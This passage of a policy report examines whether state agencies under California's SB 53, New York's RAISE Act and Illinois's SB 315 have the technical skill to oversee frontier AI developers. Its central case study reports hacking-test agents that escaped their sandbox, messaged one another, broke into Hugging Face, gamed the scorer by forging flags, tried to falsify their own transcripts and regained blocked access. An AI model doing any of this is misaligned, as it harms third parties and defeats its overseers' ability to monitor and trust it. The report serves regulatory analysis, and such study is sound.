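# Can state regulators acquire enough technical skill to check frontier AI developers?

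## What do state laws ask regulators to check, and who does the checking?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. They can hold a conversation, write software, analyze data and work through long tasks with little supervision. A developer trains a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on huge quantities of text and other data. The chips and electricity cost so much that only a handful of companies train models at the largest scale. *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (JURIST, 2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples.

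Three American states now have laws about the gravest harms frontier AI models might cause. California's governor signed the first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). In their findings for SB 53, California's legislators named the dangers of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over a model. They also observed that the major developers already published safety policies voluntarily, but that some gave the public and the government too little information.

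All three laws put state agencies in charge of overseeing some of the world's most technically advanced companies. How much skill the agencies need depends on what they have to do, and the statutes as written require rather less than the word "oversight" suggests.

### Which companies and which risks

The three acts share nearly all their definitions. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. It is a frontier model if its training, including later rounds, took more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

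Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents, but the main penalty clause in each act covers only large developers. If a small company with a very capable model did not report a serious incident, the state could not fine it under these clauses.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm also has to come about in one of these ways:

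- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere does not count, nor does lawful activity by the federal government. These laws do not cover biased hiring tools, fake images or chatbots that harm children, though states regulate some of them separately.

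Summaries of New York's law may be out of date. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on December 19, 2025, after negotiating with lawmakers to replace much of it, and signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original covered only models that had cost more than $100 million in computing to train. The final version dropped that test and adopted California's definition, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, was written after Illinois's signing in July 2026 but still describes New York's law as having the $100 million test and a threshold of 100 casualties. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*,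 has no cost test and sets the threshold at 50 people.

### What developers must publish and report

Each large developer must write a frontier AI framework, the central document, post it on its website and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does then, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

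None of the legislatures set a standard that a framework's contents must meet. A developer picks its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and it breaks the law if it fails to do what it wrote. New York's law is slightly more demanding than the others. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois ask how the company "approaches" them. If a company posted a very thin document, a lawyer for the state could perhaps argue that it doesn't meet New York's requirement.

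Developers must issue a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the time they release it. A smaller developer's report covers little more than basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Illinois calls for these summaries to be machine-readable.

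Developers may redact text where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. None of the three acts requires them to give the unredacted text to the state.

The government receives two kinds of document confidentially. One is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of a developer's models, which large developers send every three months by default. In California a company can set another reasonable schedule by giving written notice, but in New York the agency has to agree to it. Companies must summarize the assessments they have made, but this duty does not by itself oblige them to make one every quarter.

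The other confidential document is the report of a critical safety incident. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

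Deception by a model is the only incident on the list that can qualify before anyone has been hurt, so it is the most useful warning. It is also the hardest to judge, because someone has to decide whether the model's behavior was deception or an ordinary error, and whether it shows that catastrophe has become more likely. The developer will usually make that judgment first, because its duty to report begins only once it has discovered an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the agencies are required to review only developers' reports.

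California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. In all three states, an imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours, and the developer must warn the appropriate police or public safety body. The report can be very short. Each state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model.

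### Which agency does what

California divides the work among several bodies. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes, receives incident reports and the summaries about internal use. The attorney general enforces the law and receives reports from whistleblowers. The Department of Technology must advise the Legislature each year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether the definitions still fit the technology. As part of this, it must consider whether an outsider could verify that the law covers a given company or model. Under another law, the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) is responsible for certifying private organizations to review AI models.

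New York gave the job of checking developers to a new office in its Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) receives the filings and writes the rules, and the attorney general brings the cases.

Illinois followed California in choosing an emergency agency as administrator, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS). But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also sends incident reports to the attorney general at the same time and requires both offices to review them. In California and New York, the office that can sue does not receive the reports directly. New York's DIGIT must "consider" passing them to the attorney general where appropriate, and California's Cal OES may pass them to appropriate state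 agencies. Much then depends on whether someone in the receiving office recognizes that a report matters.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Receives incident reports | Cal OES | DIGIT, within DFS | IEMA-OHS and attorney general |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
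| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Agency's power to make rules | Only to recognize equivalent federal rules | General | No general clause in the act |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who sues | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
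| Agency's first annual incident report | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

The acts require little review. Each requires the receiving agency to review developers' incident reports, but none requires it to review their frameworks, transparency reports or quarterly summaries. Developers do not have to send their frameworks to the state; they post them online, where officials can read them like anyone else. In a year with few or no incidents, an agency could therefore meet its legal duty to review without reading any safety plans.

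An attorney general can seek penalties when a large developer publishes a document that does not comply, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or departs from its own framework. A checklist may be enough to prove that a document does not comply. But to prove that a company misstated the danger of its model or skipped a safeguard it had promised, the state's lawyers would need someone who understands how companies test and secure models. They would also have to overcome the defense that a statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

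This reliance on disclosure was deliberate. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three acts as versions of one "core regulatory template". Illinois's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, whom the developer hires and pays.

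### What the agencies can do beyond receiving documents

DIGIT has the strongest powers. The New York State Senate text authorizes it to adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act and to consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as information after an incident, sharing plans and protocols, and delivery of the frameworks to the office. DIGIT could use a rule to fill some of the gaps described above. Its power to adopt rules is broad, but the examples all concern documents, so it is doubtful that DIGIT could also use a rule to compel access to a model.

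Cal OES can make regulations only to recognize a federal incident-reporting regime as equivalent to California's. A developer that complies with the federal regime then also satisfies the state reporting duty. DIGIT has the same option, but a New York developer that takes the federal route must still send DIGIT copies of its reports. In Illinois, IEMA-OHS lists equivalent federal rules on its website, and complying with them can substitute for complying with all of SB 315. Illinois's test for equivalence is stricter, because the federal rules must include independent audits comparable to its own. SB 315 has no general rulemaking clause, so it gives IEMA-OHS no stated power to expand what developers report, apart from deciding what goes on a registration form.

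In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a current disclosure statement and paying its share of the agency's costs. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and three contact people, one of whom must take the agency's inquiries. This registration requirement resembles a license, except that neither agency has a stated power to refuse a filing because a model seems unsafe. After notice and a hearing, the agency can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a company that does not file. A full year of penalties comes to $365,000, less than a tenth of one percent of revenue for any company large enough to owe it.

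None of the acts authorizes the administering agency to subpoena records, question engineers under oath, inspect premises, run its own tests on a model, delay a release or order a shutdown, which are powers that regulators in other fields commonly have. Illinois comes closest to a right to demand information by letting IEMA-OHS and the attorney general ask for the auditor's report, which the developer may redact. DFS routinely examines banks and insurers under other laws, but the RAISE Act does not extend that practice to AI developers.

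Attorneys general are better placed. These acts leave intact their investigative powers under other state laws, and once they sue, they can obtain internal records through discovery. But they need a reason to start an investigation, and for an office that cannot inspect anything, reports from well-informed employees may be the best source of information. California and Illinois have tried to encourage such reports by barring developers from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of critical incidents and report a serious danger or a violation to the state. New York's amended article has no such section.

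### Federal preemption

All of these duties could disappear if federal law preempts, or displaces, state law, as President Donald Trump's administration wants. On December 11, 2025, Trump issued an executive order that called for a national AI policy in place of a "patchwork" of state rules and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The department created the task force on January 9, 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*. The order does not itself change state laws. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* notes that they stay in force until a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

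The department's first interventions were against other kinds of AI law. In April 2026 it joined a suit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado statute on "algorithmic discrimination", the only state law the executive order had singled out (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). This appears to have been the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Colorado had repealed the statute by July, but it was still at the center of the federal campaign (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). In August the department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of people (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026).

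Neither case touches the frontier laws, and the argument against Colorado would not transfer easily. The Justice Department claimed that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies guard against unequal effects on groups defined by race or sex. A duty to publish a safety framework involves no such groups, so a challenge to SB 53 would need a different theory. (A second Justice Department task force, which Dille (2026) described in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is a separate body.)

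The order does not seem to have deterred state legislators. Six months later, states were regulating AI more and more, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 a few weeks after that.

Congress is the more serious threat to these laws because it can override them outright. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and catastrophic-risk assessment, which are almost exactly the subjects of the state acts, according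 to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A draft from Senate negotiators in September went further. It would override state AI laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, a power that no state has given its own regulator (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026, citing Reuters).

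Congress had enacted none of these by early December 2026. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it, and preemption would override the other two acts as well. New York and Illinois will therefore start administering their laws on January 1, 2027 without knowing how long they will be able to continue.

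## What skills does each kind of check require?

A state has "enough skill" only in relation to a particular check. A clerk can confirm that a developer has posted a safety framework, but finding out whether an unreleased model could carry out a serious cyberattack takes several kinds of specialist and the model itself. The things a state might want to do fall into five levels of checking, roughly in order of difficulty:

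| Level of checking | People | Information | What goes wrong without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirming that documents are filed and complete | Clerk, with a lawyer for doubtful cases | The filings, and a list of who should have filed | A company that files nothing escapes notice |
| 2. Judging their substance | Lawyer, machine-learning researcher, security engineer, biosecurity expert | Unredacted frameworks and test results | A plan that reads well but would not work gets through |
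| 3. Assessing an incident report | Security engineer, machine-learning researcher, lawyer | Logs, records of what the model did, staff to question | The agency accepts the company's first version of events |
| 4. Testing a model | Machine-learning engineers, plus experts in the danger concerned | The model, preferably with its safeguards off, and computing power | A weak test makes a dangerous model look safe |
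| 5. Inspecting unreleased models and confirming that an ordered halt has happened | Security engineers and machine-learning researchers with access to the company's systems | An inventory of models and copies, and records of their use | A copy keeps running |

The state acts require agencies to review only incident reports (level 3) and do not explicitly authorize them to work at levels 4 and 5. In practice the levels overlap, because an official may need to understand how a company tests its models to judge its report, as happened in the summer of 2026.

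### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks based on real flaws in popular software. A model proves it has completed a task by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Each agent (a copy of a model working on a task) ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they could install software through an in-house service that fetched packages for them.

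The agents found flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet. They also used it to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale.

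Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on July 20 and disclosed the link the next day.

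### Reading the documents

A completeness check (level 1) is mostly clerical. An official confirms that the framework addresses each of the statute's ten subjects and compares the dates of model releases with those of transparency reports. It is harder to know which companies should have filed. Outsiders can often find a company's revenue, but only the developer knows exactly how much computing went into a model. Someone may have to estimate that amount before the state can challenge a company that has not filed. In August 2026, seven months after SB 53 took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to Mission Local.

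A flawless completeness check would not have warned regulators of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report for its research model because it had not released the model. Among the required documents, only the framework's passage on internal use and the confidential quarterly summaries might have mentioned the danger.

To check substance (level 2), an official has to judge whether the company's plan would work. For biological weapons, this requires a biosecurity expert who knows the published science and the practical obstacles in a laboratory and can judge what a model adds. A machine-learning researcher can judge whether the company's tests would detect a dangerous ability, and a security engineer can judge whether its defenses would hold.

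This case shows what a security engineer contributes. In its first public statement on the hack, OpenAI (2026) described its testing environment as "highly isolated", with network access only for installing packages through a proxy, or go-between. A lawyer would find nothing wrong with that description, but a security engineer would ask whether the proxy could itself reach the internet and whether different agents shared an account on it, both of which were true until early July.

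Officials at this level also have to check whether a company is following its own plan. After the hack, AI safety experts argued that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. In August, OpenAI itself announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security (Fortune, 2026). If a company's framework promises extra safeguards at such a threshold, officials need to know when the model crossed it to judge whether the company kept its promise. Disputing the company's date would require someone who understands the tests.

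### Judging an incident report

New York's law was not yet in force in July, but OpenAI's statement of July 21 gives a fair idea of what a 72-hour report (level 3) could contain. It came out a day after the company linked its agents to the attack. It identified GPT-5.6 Sol and mentioned a more capable unreleased model, disclosed that both had reduced safeguards, and outlined how they got out and what they did. This is a good deal more than the "short and plain statement" that the law demands. It still left out much of what an officer would need to know, as later accounts by OpenAI and METR made clear:

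| What an officer would ask | OpenAI's statement of July 21 | What emerged by August 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agents work together? | Mentioned "a combination" of models, but no communication between agents | Agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board |
| Did they try to hide what they did? | No mention | Agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and sometimes succeeded |
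| Had there been earlier warnings? | No mention | OpenAI staff saw forbidden internet access in late May, and security alerts followed on June 27 and July 5 |
| Did they reach anyone besides Hugging Face? | No other victim named | Agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services |

An officer would have to know enough to ask these questions and follow the answers. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists a dozen more, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, and whether any of the harm was continuing. A security engineer could assess the answer about the sandbox, which would describe a network. The answer about incentives would call for a machine-learning researcher, because it would concern how OpenAI had trained and scored the models. New York allows but does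 not require a developer to amend its report when it learns more, so an agency that doesn't ask may hear nothing further.

The officer must also decide whether the law covers the incident. Nobody had died or suffered physical injury, which left only the category for models that deceive their developers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that California's law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to provoke the deception, and ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking. Arnold and Llerena thought this part of the definition was arguably met but were less sure about the rest. They pointed out in July that public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to conceal anything, and that it was hard to argue that a hack with limited damage showed a materially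 higher risk of catastrophe.

On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The best evidence on whether there had been any deception became public only on August 26, when METR published evidence that agents had tried to tamper with their own transcripts, the step-by-step records of what they did. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. Snow may still have been right, because the law also requires the deception to show increased catastrophic risk.

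Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, produced that evidence over six days at OpenAI's offices, with access the company gave voluntarily. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". A state agency could do the same, but it would need staff who could tell when the AI had misread a transcript.

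Even the deadline can depend on technical judgment, because New York's 72 hours start when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. The period would have started around July 20 if the incident was the break-in at Hugging Face, but it might have started weeks before if the incident was the agents' earlier evasion of OpenAI's controls. On June 27, according to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. The company has said that the significance of those messages was not apparent to the leaders handling the response in early July. To judge whether it should have been, a lawyer would need an engineer's help to determine what a competent security team would have inferred.

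### Why testing takes judgment

To test a model (level 4), an official chooses a danger, finds or builds tasks that measure it, gives the model suitable tools and instructions, runs it many times, reads what it did and decides what the results mean. Software can run the tasks and add up the scores. Interpreting them is harder, and there is no settled method. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) pointed to the lack of a "rigorous science of AI evaluation". Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the report, and it strongly influenced SB 53.

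A low score may reflect a weak tester. OpenAI turned off its filters for ExploitGym because a tester who leaves them on mainly learns how well the filters work. The amount of reasoning matters too, since most of the agents that drove the Hugging Face attack used a great deal of it. A short test of the same model that used little compute might have found nothing alarming. In results that Willison quotes from the ExploitGym paper, Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Claude Opus 4.6. An official who saw only the scores could not tell whether the newer model was worse at hacking, refused more often or had been given poorly chosen tools.

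The test itself may be faulty. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR found that some tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the specified flaw in the intended way. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. A tester who knew only the overall score would have missed both the fault in the test and the behavior it provoked.

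High scores can also mislead. Within hours, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them produce the right flag without hacking the target. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so a regulator relying on the score would have credited the model with break-ins it had not made.

Perhaps the hardest problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently than in ordinary use, good results reveal little about what it will do after release. The ExploitGym agents reasoned at length about how the test would score them, and some read the benchmark's paper and code to find out. They wrongly concluded that the scorer would also examine their transcripts, so they tried to falsify them. OpenAI calls such reasoning about the grader "metagaming".

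These agents were trying to pass, so the incident is not evidence that models hide dangerous abilities to look safe. But a model that can work out how a scorer operates and alter the record being scored could in principle hide such abilities too. A tester has to check for this by reading the model's reasoning and comparing its behavior in obvious tests with its behavior in disguised ones.

Evaluation awareness is also a problem for officials who never run a test. Developers usually publish their test results in system cards, long documents that accompany new models, and New York accepts these as transparency reports. Before relying on reassuring results, officials should find out whether the developer checked for evaluation awareness and how it responded to what it found.

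### Inspecting unreleased models and confirming a halt

Legislators have proposed shutdown requirements. To confirm that a company had halted a model (level 5), an inspector would need a list of every copy of the model and of any models derived from it. The inspector would then compare the list with records of computing use, check who could still access the weights, and look for anything the model had left behind.

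OpenAI's own cleanup shows how easily a company can report a complete halt that isn't complete, even when nobody lies. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family had stopped, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On July 29, it found and shut down another, little-used version. An inspector who accepted the company's word on July 23 would have certified an incomplete halt.

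On July 19, agents based on a different research model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the first model would not have prevented this, and neither would confirming that OpenAI had made the repairs it planned after the July 5 alert. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8 by another route. An inspector would have had to find a flaw that OpenAI's own engineers had missed to catch that route.

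### Can legal tools take the place of expertise?

A state could try to avoid most of this work by relying on what developers disclose instead of running its own tests. The developers already employ the specialists, so the law can require the companies to tell the truth and penalize them if they don't. Lawyers can bring a case over a false statement, protect whistleblowers and issue subpoenas. If a company's documents are published, outside experts can criticize them for free.

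The Hugging Face case gives this argument some support. AI executives soon called for more detail than OpenAI's first statement had given, and on July 24 the company promised to publish a technical report, according to Fortune (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued OpenAI, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) had announced its own subpoena in August, though Alabama has no frontier AI law like California's.

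But someone has to notice a problem before a lawyer can act on it. Hugging Face's security team caught the intruders, and OpenAI traced them to its own tests and said so publicly, before the attorneys general got involved. If Hugging Face had missed the attack or OpenAI had kept quiet, they might have had nothing to investigate. KQED observed that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it. According to Mission Local, Reuters later linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

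Penalties for false statements are also weak because an honest mistake and a lie can look the same from outside. OpenAI's July 21 statement described agents that broke into Hugging Face to steal test solutions. METR later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the scorer worked. There is no sign that OpenAI meant to mislead. But an officer without access to the transcripts, or the training to read them, could not have told whether the statement was wrong, let alone whether the error was innocent.

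Whistleblowers come closest to solving this problem, because an engineer who reports a false statement has already spotted it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees in California can go to the authorities when they believe a developer has failed to report a critical safety incident, has misled the public about its framework or is not following it. At OpenAI, some staff had seen forbidden internet access by late May. But insiders can misjudge what they see, as the advice to let the test continue on June 27 suggests. The agency must also understand the tip. The June 27 alert was for a "port sweep", a search across a network for ways to connect to its machines. Someone in the state office would have to know why an AI agent doing this was worrying.

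Subpoenas can produce more material than a law office can use. The main message board alone held more than 70,000 messages and files. State lawyers can hire experts once they have a case, so a shortage of technical staff matters less during a lawsuit than when they are deciding whether they have grounds to sue.

Publication works well for frameworks and transparency reports, which anyone can read. Arnold and Llerena say outsiders, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, asked many of the most useful questions about the hack. The outsiders could ask them because OpenAI had voluntarily published an account of it. Incident reports filed with California are closed to public-records requests, and the state's annual report on them will be anonymized, as CalMatters notes. New York's annual report will also be anonymized. The documents that most need an expert reader will therefore go only to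 officials, who may have no expert to read them.

Bommasani and colleagues called their approach "trust but verify." They paired whistleblower protection and public reporting with third-party evaluation, and did not claim that disclosure alone would be enough. An agency that relies mainly on legal tools still needs at least one security engineer and one machine-learning researcher who can read a brief incident report, see what is missing and ask for it. New York's DIGIT could also use its rulemaking power to require a follow-up report after every incident, with questions those specialists had written in advance.

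## How many people do the state offices have, and who pays for them?

Both people New York has chosen to carry out the RAISE Act are lawyers. On September 21, 2026, Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, who will oversee the law's rollout as deputy director. Gilman previously headed compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California, and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The announcement came almost six months after Hochul signed the final law and a little over three months before it takes effect. Spangler's report doesn't give the office's headcount or budget.

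Starting with a lawyer makes sense because DIGIT's first jobs are to write rules, design forms, work out what to charge developers and set up a confidential channel for their reports. The office opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). But incident reports could start arriving on January 1, 2027, and lawyers alone cannot judge them. If DIGIT has not hired technical staff by then, it will have to borrow them from elsewhere in DFS or pay consultants.

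DFS is big enough to absorb a small technical team. The governor's proposed budget for 2025–26 gave it a workforce of 1,441, according to *DFS FY26 Narrative* (2025), a summary by PEF, a state employees' union. The department expected to lose 194 people that year and hire 244. Twenty more posts would add less than a tenth to that hiring, so finding people with the right skills at a state salary is a bigger obstacle than the number of posts.

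Any headcount that DIGIT publishes will probably overstate how many people work on frontier developers. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) explains that Hochul planned the office to oversee New York's AI and digital technology laws in general. Its duties may also grow, because Hochul said at the September news conference that the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Confirming that a kill switch works would be level 5 work, the hardest on the scale.

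The other lawyer is Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the Economic Justice Division of the New York attorney general's office. Phillips will lead the office's new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET), which Attorney General Letitia James announced on November 17. ASSET will bring the state's cases under the RAISE Act. It will also help enforce laws on chatbots that talk to suicidal users, chatbot features that could harm children, and intimate images made or altered with AI, according to *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (Fox-Sowell, 2026).

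James's office was still hiring for ASSET in mid-November, and neither Fox-Sowell nor EconoTimes gives a number of posts or a budget. The unit will presumably hire some engineers, since one of its jobs is to provide technical expertise to investigators throughout the attorney general's office. Those investigators will then compete for the engineers' time. A suit over a dangerous chatbot might well take priority over reviewing a framework that nobody has complained about, because the suit has identifiable victims.

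### California and Illinois

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have created a specialist body called the Board of Frontier Models, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 spread the work among existing agencies instead. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the bill's provisions in 34 points, none of which creates a team at Cal OES, sets a number of staff or charges developers for the cost. The size of the team therefore depends on what Cal OES requests in the state budget and what the Legislature approves, and work on AI has to compete for that money with work on fires and earthquakes.

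Cal OES may show the confidential summaries about internal use only to staff with a specific need to know their contents, so it cannot pass them to whoever is free. The attorney general, GovOps, Cal OES and the Department of Technology all owe their first reports under the act around January 1, 2027.

SB 53 gives GovOps a route to outside experts through a 14-member consortium within the agency. Four members would come from universities and national laboratories, and another four would be experts in technology and AI. But its task is to plan a public computing cluster, and the act establishes the consortium only if the Legislature appropriates the money. GovOps's other new job is to certify private organizations to review AI models, and the consortium's members would not be staff who could do that. In September 2026, Newsom ordered officials to speed up the certification system, Fox-Sowell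 reports.

IEMA-OHS in Illinois is also an emergency agency with a great deal of other work, but it has two advantages over Cal OES. Illinois charges large developers a share of the cost, and those developers' framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028, so for a year the agency mainly has to handle registrations and incident reports.

### How New York's fee works

The RAISE Act makes large frontier developers pay for their own oversight. DFS is to assess them "in pro rata shares" for its operating expenses in administering the act, including "all direct and indirect costs". Smaller frontier developers pay nothing, even though DIGIT must review their incident reports too. The act does not apply to New York's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI, so they don't pay either. If a company doesn't pay on time, DIGIT can hold a hearing and impose a penalty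 equal to the amount owed.

The New York State Senate bill sets no maximum or formula for the charges. "Pro rata" means in proportion, but the bill does not specify in proportion to what. DFS could split the total equally, or in proportion to revenue or the number of models each company operates in New York. The choice matters because the companies differ so much in size. If DFS used revenue and included affiliates, a company like Google would pay far more than a specialist like Anthropic, mostly because of its advertising revenue.

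The fee's main limit is its purpose. It can clearly pay for people who register developers, review incident reports, write rules and prepare the annual report. Whether it can pay for testing models is much less clear, since the act gives DIGIT no duty to test them. DIGIT might argue that it needs some testing for the annual report, which must include any information the office "deems relevant to frontier model safety". A developer could reply that this phrase lets DIGIT pass on information it already has, not build a laboratory at the developer's expense. DIGIT's general rulemaking power might help, but only if a rule about testing would count as implementing the act.

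The fee also seems not to cover DIGIT's work under other laws, so if an engineer works on both frontier models and children's chatbots, DFS will have to pay part of the salary from other funds. It is uncertain whether ASSET could receive any of the fee money, because DFS sets the fee to cover the cost of "administering" the act, and a lawsuit by the attorney general is more naturally called enforcing it.

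The fee provision takes effect only with the rest of the act, but DIGIT needs staff before then, so the state has to find the start-up money elsewhere, even if it recovers that money later. The fee also doesn't create posts by itself, because the Legislature still has to appropriate the money before DFS can spend it.

### An illustration: a 20-person technical office

To estimate what technical staff would cost DIGIT, suppose it wanted 20. That number is arbitrary and well below the technical staff of the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a national body that tests frontier models.

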